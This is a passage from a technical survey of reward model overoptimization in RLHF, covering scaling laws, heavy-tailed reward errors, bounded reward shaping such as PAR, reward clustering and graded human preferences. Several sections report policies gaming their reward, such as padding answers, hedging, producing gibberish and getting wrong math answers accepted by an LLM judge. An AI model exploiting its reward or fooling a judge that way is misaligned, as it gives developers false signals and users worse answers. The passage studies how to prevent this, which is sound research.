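A Bradley-Terry preference score, unlike a count of passed tests, has no maximum. If an answer scores 6 points above a typical one, the model predicts that people would prefer it 99.75% of the time. Another 6 points would raise that to 99.9994%, a change too small to detect with any realistic number of comparisons. Training on the raw score nevertheless rewards the second 6 points as much as the first.

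Very high scores are also the least trustworthy. People usually compare answers from an earlier version of the policy, so a score far above those answers' scores is an extrapolation.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy keeps pushing such a score up. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

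Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score $R$ closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold score there. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked only like early stopping, halting the policy sooner without improving the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

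*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve. If the quality of the starting policy's answers follows a normal distribution, raising the average by $\delta$ standard deviations costs at least $\delta^2/2$ in KL divergence. A divergence of 2 therefore buys at most 2 standard deviations, and a divergence of 8 buys at most 4. The number of comparisons sets another limit. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

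$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain divergence, the comparisons can't support any further gain. The bound explains why quality stops rising, but not why it then falls.

Aouad and colleagues varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.53 to 3.55 over that range. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. More preference data therefore seems to raise the peak, but slowly. These experiments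 used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted samples, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning reaches the same peaks.

### Errors with heavy tails

The calculation for the normal distribution relies on extreme scores being extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what can happen when they are not. They write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

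$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence from the starting policy below that limit. They construct such a policy by moving a small share of the starting policy's answers into the far tail of the reward distribution. The table applies this construction to a heavy tail, where the chance of a reward above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, and to a light tail, where it is $e^{-x}$.

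| Tail | Change to the policy | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1% of answers moved above 1,000 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 0.01% moved above 100,000 | about 15 | 0.002 |
| Light | 1% moved above 1,000 | about 10 | 9.9 |
| Light | 0.01% moved above 100,000 | about 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less KL divergence when the policy shifts probability to rarer and more extreme answers. In the second row, training leaves 99.99% of answers unchanged. If true quality is light-tailed, the average quality of such a policy must stay close to where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

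The theorem assumes that the reward has a finite average and depends only on the finished text, as it does in most RLHF. It doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality. But it proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise the reward and the KL divergence together. They also prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's true quality without limit.

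#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

A model with a limited answer length can write only finitely many answers, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they could still behave that way over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues looked for this behavior in two open reward models. The 7-billion-parameter Starling model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 were approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

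They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain about 0.02 points of reward. The same divergence could restrict the policy to roughly the best two answers in a million.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made the tail heavier by raising the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This doesn't change the ranking of any two answers, but at a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and 1.5 becomes 25.6, so the highest-scoring answers dominate the updates. When they trained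 a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with GRPO and a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

The collapse didn't occur when they replaced the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more severely. The two heavy-tailed policies in the table would have order-2 Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 16.1, so moving further into the tail increases the penalty instead of reducing it.

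In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model with nonsensical sequences of tokens. The rewards developed a heavy upper tail without any transformation. A reward model whose scores have a light tail on ordinary text can therefore still produce a heavy one when a policy is trained to exploit its weaknesses.

Over-optimisation can also happen without heavy tails. If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the reassuring theorem seems to conflict with the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors aren't independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward, such as padding, may also make an answer worse.

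A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing 1% of the answers can raise the average by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues caution that a bound can also distort the goal. Capped rewards, for example, would give a trading program no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses. This objection is weaker for preference scores, because once a score is far above the reference, raising it further barely changes what people would choose.

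### Rewarding the chance of beating a reference answer

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded reward called Preference as Reward (PAR). They take an answer's score, subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, and apply the sigmoid function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

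The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer from the starting model. By default, Fu and colleagues average this estimate over ten reference answers, but using one worked about as well.

Wang and colleagues earlier proposed the log-sigmoid transformation, which takes the logarithm of this probability. The table compares the two, using the same reference for both.

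| Score above the reference | PAR | PAR's gain from one more point | Log-sigmoid | Log-sigmoid's gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −4.02 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Above the reference, both rewards level off in nearly the same way. Below it, PAR also levels off, while the log-sigmoid reward keeps falling by almost one point for each point the score drops. Training with the log-sigmoid reward therefore focuses mostly on the worst answers, while training with PAR focuses mostly on answers close to the reference, where the policy starts.

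In practice the two methods also use different references. Wang and colleagues set their reference for helpfulness at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so the log-sigmoid reward stays steep until an answer scores higher than most of that model's answers.

The logarithm helps when a developer wants to combine several goals. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. The first answer, which is good in both respects, therefore gets the higher combined reward.

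Wang and colleagues tested the transformation with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model. They trained with many penalty strengths to compare policies at similar distances from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score at every distance. It also reduced two behaviors that the raw score had encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse.

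### Six rewards compared

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other ways of reshaping the score. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. After each model had trained for one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared that model's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below adjust for answer length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

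| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Answer length, relative to the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

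Training on the raw score ruined the model. In one example, a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and got a meaningless string of technical and mystical phrases. In another, from a run on a different dataset, a user wanted to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas, and the model praised Caribbean beaches at length without comparing the prices.

These figures are from the end of the run, so the gap between the raw score and PAR is larger than it would be with good early stopping. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives a developer more time to notice that the reward has levelled off and to stop training.

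#### Why clipping failed

Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have an upper bound. Clipping seems to meet that requirement and still gave a win rate of zero. The explanation is probably that its bound moves. The clipped reward is

$$r_{\text{clip}}=\min\{\max\{r,\ \mu-s\},\ \mu+s\},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores. Suppose that at first $\mu=0$ and $s=2$. An answer with a score of 6 then gets a reward of 2. If the policy's average score later rises to 6, the upper limit moves to 8 and the same answer gets 6. At any moment the reward is bounded, but over the whole run the policy can keep increasing it. A fixed ceiling works differently. When Fu and colleagues simply capped the raw score at 5, the policy exploited the reward model less.

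Where the reward levels off also matters. One test replaced PAR's sigmoid with one that was three times as steep and centred 3 points above the reference score. This sigmoid is also bounded between 0 and 1, but it gives almost no reward for modest improvements and most of its reward for moving from 2 to 4 points above the reference. The policy trained with it learned slowly at first and later exploited the reward model. PAR's estimated probabilities matched the judge's actual win rates only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. The shifted sigmoid gives nearly all its reward above that score, while PAR gives only the last fifth of its reward there.

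#### Why min-max rescaling worked

Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The reward stays between 0 and 1 but doesn't level off, since each additional point of score within the range raises it by the same amount. Min-max rescaling nearly matched PAR, which suggests that levelling off accounted for little of the improvement during the first pass through the data.

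The KL penalty offers a simpler explanation. Fu and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005 for all these rewards, and shrinking a reward makes the penalty proportionally stronger. If the scores seen so far span 20 points, min-max rescaling is equivalent to training on the raw score with a penalty of 0.1. In a separate test with the raw score, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Standardising divides by one standard deviation instead of the full range. For thousands of roughly normal scores, the range is about seven standard deviations, so standardising gave a much weaker effective penalty, which may be why it failed.

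PAR also strengthens the effective penalty, but how much depends on the score. Near the reference, one point of score adds at most 0.25 to the reward, so the penalty coefficient of 0.005 has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.02 on the raw score. The equivalent coefficient is about 0.05 at 2 points above the reference and about 2 at 6 points above. PAR therefore restrains the policy fairly lightly at first and strongly once its scores are high.

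This difference may explain why the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but stayed high with PAR when Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass. A fair test of the two reward shapes would tune the penalty separately for each reward or compare policies at equal KL divergence. Wang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence for the log-sigmoid reward, so their result is better evidence that levelling off itself helps.

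The log-sigmoid reward's poor result in the table is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. The model trained with this reward won 53.8% of the AlpacaEval comparisons before the adjustment for length, and it scored above the starting model on MT-Bench. Fu and colleagues also used the same penalty for every reward, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty for their transformation.

#### Improving the reward model or the training instead

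Averaging reward models can also prevent this kind of collapse without a ceiling. Fu and colleagues trained five, averaged their weights and used the resulting model's raw score. The policy's win rate was 60.7%, although it too declined during the second pass.

A ceiling also doesn't correct errors in the scores below it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using another language model to judge whether its answers were correct. The small model learned to get wrong answers accepted, even though the judge was given the right answer. As this happened, the gradients became much larger and the true success rate collapsed. Ackermann and colleagues prevented this by penalising large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in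 the reward. This worked better than a KL penalty and left the reward unchanged.

### A smaller effect under GRPO

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the raw score on a second preference dataset, HH-RLHF, using four models and several algorithms. With PPO, the raw score drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and caused a similar collapse in Llama 3.1-8B, while PAR prevented both. PAR made little difference for Qwen3-4B, which was stable with either reward. Two of the researchers judged 200 answers and agreed with the automatic judge about three-quarters of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

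With GRPO, the raw score caused no such collapse. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen's win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with PAR (81%). Because GRPO has no critic, Fu and colleagues conclude that much of PAR's benefit comes from making scores easier for the critic to predict. Large and shifting raw scores are hard to predict, and the critic's errors affect the policy's updates.

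GRPO's arithmetic may be another explanation. Take three answers that score 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. Their raw scores give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. PAR converts the scores to rewards of 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the gaps again and gives advantages of −1.37, +0.36 and +1.00. GRPO therefore undoes most of the levelling off whenever all the answers in a group score far above the reference. PAR might help more with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, but Fu and colleagues did not test that.

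#### What the variance theorem guarantees

Fu and colleagues support their account of the critic with a theorem. The critic learns to predict the return $G_t$, the sum of all rewards from token $t$ onwards, in which each token of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is below 1, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[G_t]\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

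Many RLHF set-ups use a discount factor of 1, so that the final score counts equally for every token. The right-hand side is then infinite, so the theorem gives no bound. The theorem is hardly more useful for the UltraFeedback experiments, which used a discount factor of 0.999, because the bound is then 1,000,000 for a reward between 0 and 1.

A much tighter bound is available without discounting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score is given once, at the end of the answer, and only the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. Any quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so PAR contributes no more than that to the variance of the return, however long the answer is. The raw score has no comparable limit. But the same bound holds for min-max rescaling, so it can't explain why PAR kept working during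 the second pass when min-max rescaling did not.

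## Meaningless score differences, and rounding scores into levels

A ceiling removes the reward for extreme scores but leaves the small differences between the scores of ordinary answers, many of which don't reflect a difference in quality. If a user asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, the men's singles champion is as good an answer as either of the women's doubles champions, but a reward model with a continuous scale will almost never give all three the same score. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversensitivity" for this tendency to score equally good answers differently. To address it, they round the scores into a few levels before training on them.

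### How GRPO enlarges a tiny gap

Suppose a policy writes eight correct and equally good answers, and a reward model scores four of them 0.500 and the other four 0.501. The mean is 0.5005 and the standard deviation 0.0005, so GRPO gives the first four an advantage of −1 and the other four +1. A pass/fail check would produce the same advantages if half the answers were wrong. Since all eight are correct, it would pass them all, and there would be no update.

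The problem nearly disappears if one of the eight answers is wrong and scores 0.2, because the standard deviation then rises to about 0.1. The seven correct answers all get advantages of about +0.38, and the gap of 0.001 changes these by only 0.01. GRPO therefore enlarges meaningless differences mainly in groups where all the answers are about equally good, and such groups become more common as the policy improves.

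Viswanathan and colleagues argue that these differences are often systematic, so they don't cancel out over many groups as random differences largely would. Preference data reflect the quality of the answers and also the tastes and habits of the people who compared them, and a reward model learns both. If its scores are consistently a little higher for one style of writing, repeated updates push the policy towards that style. Razin and colleagues showed that reward variance speeds up learning, but by this argument it is useful only when it comes from real differences in quality.

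### Measuring oversensitivity

Let $r(a)$ be the score of answer $a$ and $u(a)$ its true quality, a whole number, so that many answers can share the best level. Let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance, so that a gap of $\epsilon$ or less counts as a tie. Viswanathan and colleagues judge a reward model by two probabilities:

$$\text{discriminative ability}=\Pr\big(r(a)>r(b)+\epsilon \,\big|\, u(a)>u(b)\big),$$
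$$\text{specificity}=\Pr\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \,\big|\, u(a)=u(b)\big).$$

Discriminative ability is the chance of ranking a better answer above a worse one. Specificity is the chance of treating two equally good answers as equal, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

For the Wimbledon question, they scored eight names with two public reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM. Seven of the names are below.

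| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

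Strýcová and Hsieh won their title together, yet Skywork V1's scores for them are 6.5 points apart. It also scores Farah, a correct answer, below Sock, a wrong one. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25% on this question. ArmoRM does worse on both measures, with a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of 18.7% at a tolerance of 0.008.

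The usual accuracy figure does not reveal this weakness. At zero tolerance, accuracy over all pairs of answers is a weighted average of discriminative ability and specificity. But benchmarks mostly use prompts with one best answer, which measure only discriminative ability. The best reward models agree with the labels on 94% of RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and 84% of its successor, RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 has a "Ties" section with several equally good answers per prompt, but it makes up only a sixteenth of the total score.

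### Perfect ranking with poor specificity

A reward model can rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still be highly oversensitive. For example, if wrong answers score anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 and correct ones anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, two correct answers will almost never get the same score.

Ignoring small score gaps raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. If scores are spread evenly within each band, a tolerance of $\epsilon$ gives a specificity of $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$ and a discriminative ability of $1-\epsilon^2/2$. These are 19% and 99.5% at a tolerance of 0.1, and 75% and 87.5% at a tolerance of 0.5. The average of the two measures never exceeds 83%. A threshold at 0.5, which turns every correct answer's score into 1 and every wrong answer's into 0, raises both to 100%.

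Real scores overlap, so the threshold has a cost. Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors. Suppose the average correct answer scores two standard deviations above the average wrong one. Their formulas then give these results for the raw score and for a threshold halfway between the two averages:

| Pair of answers | Result | Raw score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | Correct answer ranked higher | 92% | 71% |
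| One correct, one wrong | Tie | 0% | 27% |
| One correct, one wrong | Wrong answer ranked higher | 8% | 2.5% |
| Two equally good | Tie | 0% | 73% |

Rounding turns most of the misrankings and a fair number of the correct rankings into ties. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the halfway threshold gives a higher average of the two measures than the raw score does, for any tolerance smaller than the gap between the two levels. But this average weights the measures equally, which suits tasks with many equally good answers better than tasks where most answers differ in quality. The proof also assumes that the right threshold is known.

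### Reward clustering step by step

In practice, nobody knows the right threshold for a new prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore estimate how reliable each score is and group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart. This method, which they call reward clustering, doesn't require retraining the reward model.

It begins by scoring each answer four more times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units on each pass. The spread of the four scores, $\hat\sigma_i$, estimates the uncertainty of the original score. For each pair of answers, the method then calculates the probability that their scores lie within a chosen distance $\Delta$ of each other:

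$$P_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d+\Delta}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\Delta}{s}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two original scores, $s=\sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2}$ is their combined uncertainty, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Next the method merges the most similar answers into clusters, provided every pair in a cluster has a probability above a cutoff $p^*$. Finally it orders the clusters by average score and replaces each answer's score with the whole-number rank of its cluster.

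The settings came from 13 handwritten prompts with known groups of equally good answers. For Skywork V1, $\Delta$ is 10 points and $p^*$ is 0.8. If the repeated scores varied by about a point, the seven names in the Wimbledon table would form two clusters, with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper one. With raw scores, GRPO would give Djokovic an advantage of +1.39 and Hsieh +0.52. After clustering, both would get +1.15. But clustering doesn't repair a wrong ranking. Cabal, also a correct answer, would go from −0.38 to −0.87 because he would now share a level with the two wrong names.

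For ArmoRM, $\Delta$ is 0.08, wider than the range of its scores for this question. All the names would probably land in one cluster, so the group would produce no update. That is sensible when the scores barely separate the right names from the wrong ones, but the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

The extra scoring lengthened GRPO training by about 15%. Using 3, 8 or 12 passes instead of 4 made no difference to the results for Skywork V1. But clustering raised specificity only from 42.4% to about 43.5% in that test, so there was little improvement for the number of passes to affect.

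#### Results on the Ties benchmark

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method on the Ties section of RewardBench 2 with four reward models. They counted two scores as tied if they differed by less than a tenth of the spread of scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
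| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The size of the trade-off varies widely. For GRM, specificity nearly doubled, but discriminative ability fell by 14 points. For Skywork V2, both changes were small.

The choice of boundaries matters a great deal. Splitting each prompt's scores at the median raised specificity to about 60% but lowered discriminative ability to about 67%, and the average of the two was worse than with unrounded scores for all four models. A median split puts half the answers in each level even when most of them are equally good.

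Clustering lowered all four models' scores under the benchmark's own scoring method, with GRM falling from 67.7 to 45.1. That method gives credit for accuracy only if every good answer to a prompt outscores every bad one, so a single tie between a good and a bad answer fails the prompt. The more relevant measure depends on whether training with the rounded scores produces a better policy.

### Training on rounded scores

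#### A planted preference for hedging

In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately built a flaw into reward models. They trained the models on pairs of answers to prompts with precise instructions. Most pairs contrasted a correct answer with an incorrect one in the same tone. The rest, 10% of the pairs for one reward model and 20% for another, contrasted two equally correct answers and favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

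With the 20% reward model and raw scores, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. When asked to solve a riddle, it eventually inserted "possibly" into nearly every clause. With clustered scores, it settled on a plain answer and kept following instructions. Even the 10% reward model caused some decline with raw scores. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with the 10% reward model but failed badly with the 20% one.

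The experiment meets the conditions under which the theory predicts rounding will help, because the preference for hedging was weaker than the preference for correct answers. If a style affected the score more than correctness did, answers in that style would form the top cluster.

#### Four public reward models

The more realistic test used the four public reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO. Half of the 60,000 prompts were mathematics and instruction-following tasks, and the other half were ordinary user requests. Training used no verifier. Viswanathan and colleagues trained with each reward model's raw scores and with its clustered scores, at KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.05, three times each. With three test sets, this gave 24 comparisons. They count 10 as improvements of more than one standard deviation and the other 14 as unchanged.

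"Unchanged" covers some sizeable drops. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2% before training.

| Reward model | Penalty 0.01, raw | Clustered | Penalty 0.05, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

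For Skywork V2 with the higher penalty, one of the three clustered runs failed because the model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The standard deviation was 28 points, so the drop in accuracy is statistically meaningless. The same failure affected ArmoRM's clustered runs at the lower penalty, and it also occurred with raw scores. With the lower penalty, Skywork V2's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, which is more than the standard deviation of either set of runs, although the two sets' ranges overlap.

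Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had damaged the model. With ArmoRM, it recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the model still ended below its starting accuracy. With the Skywork models, which already worked well, clustering made little difference or did harm. These results suggest that clustering mainly protects against a poor reward model.

All the results come from one base model and one algorithm. GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns tiny score gaps into full-sized advantages, so clustering may help less with algorithms that omit this step.

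### Two other comparisons of rounded and continuous rewards

#### Empathetic conversation

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to be an empathetic companion. In one test they scored its replies with WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that they had fine-tuned on their own preference data. The policy soon learned to write longer and longer replies, up to the maximum length, because the reward model gave long replies high scores regardless of their content.

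Training on the raw score led to this behaviour after about 3,000 samples. Using the estimated probability that a reply would beat a good reference reply, much as in PAR, delayed it to about 4,000. Replacing that probability with a win or loss also delayed it but did not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to a clearer training signal. Slower learning may account for part of it, because when the reward has only two values, a group in which every reply beats the reference produces no update. The evidence is training curves for a single reward model.

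WorldPM had chosen the better reply in 98% of the test pairs, so its accuracy gave no warning.

#### Clicks and puzzles

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL* (Sweet Spot Learning), studied tasks with checkable answers. In one, a model must click the correct button in a screenshot. Any click inside the button counts as a success and earns 1 point. Wu and colleagues added a bonus of up to 0.2 for closeness to the button's centre, and rounded this bonus into four tiers. They compared this reward with a plain pass/fail reward and a continuous reward based on distance.

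| Model and tasks | Pass/fail | Continuous | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, short tasks | 75.6% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| 3B, long tasks | 49.8% | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 7B, short tasks | 82.0% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| 7B, long tasks | 55.0% | 55.1% | 56.9% |

The number of tiers also mattered. Averaged over both models and both kinds of task, two tiers gave 66.9%, four gave 70.5% and eight gave 69.6%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage over continuous rewards to lower gradient variance. With continuous rewards, the variance was 2.1 times as high on the clicking tasks and 3.5 times as high on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. They argue that clicks 45 and 50 pixels from the target are practically equivalent, but that training with a continuous reward can make one more likely and the other less likely.

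That explanation is plausible, but the variance figures are weak evidence for it. Gradient variance depends on the scale of the reward as well as its shape. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, as in the formula Wu and colleagues give, multiplying every reward by 0.68 would reduce the variance by a factor of 2.1 without making the updates more accurate. The continuous reward for clicks also came from a different method, so rounding may not be the only difference between it and the tiered reward.

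Rounding loses little when small differences in score don't matter to the task. A click near the centre of a button, for example, does the same thing as a click near its edge. These results therefore don't conflict with those of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, who trained a model to draw boxes around objects, a task where a better-fitting box is a better answer, and got the most precise boxes from the full continuous score. Wu and colleagues suggest that continuous scores might be preferable when they come from a well-calibrated reward model.

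### How finely people should grade answers

Developers also choose how many levels to use when they collect human feedback. A person can give an answer a thumbs up or down, rate it on a scale, say which of two answers is better, or say how much better it is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats the plain comparison as a special case of a graded one, with 0 and 1 as the only labels.

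#### Degrees of preference

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public preference datasets, use seven levels of preference, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to include these levels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $g$ be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other.

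- Llama 2's margin method subtracts up to 3 points from $g$ before computing the loss, so a strong preference needs a wider gap to reach the same loss.
- The HelpSteer2 method multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, which has the same effect as repeating a strong comparison up to three times.
- The soft-label method assigns each degree a probability $p$, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, and minimises $-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$.

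Only soft labels set a finite target for the gap between the two scores. With the margin or the multiplier, a wider gap always lowers the loss, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the gap is $g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 points for a probability of 0.95 and 0.62 points for 0.65. A weak preference therefore trains the reward model to keep the two scores close together.

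All three methods require someone to pick the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning them from the data. Their method divides the possible gaps into seven intervals, one for each label, with boundaries $\zeta$ that the model learns along with the scores. The probability of a label whose interval runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ is

$$\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}}-g)-\sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}}-g).$$

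The main version of the new method had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, so its advantage is real but inconsistent.

They also compared it with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, using one base model and one dataset. The number of misranked pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average gap in those pairs fell from 3.8 points to 0.5. The drop in misranked pairs is the more reliable result. The new method penalises large boundaries, which keeps its whole scale small, so its mistakes are also smaller in points, and GRPO cancels differences of scale anyway.

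The exact level people choose seems hard to predict. On 448 test comparisons, the method predicted the right level 30% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Moving every training label by one level hardly changed the benchmark results. The direction and rough strength of a preference may therefore carry most of the useful information. None of these experiments trained a policy, so they don't show whether the finer labels would reduce oversensitivity in practice.

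#### Yes or no, for a stated reason

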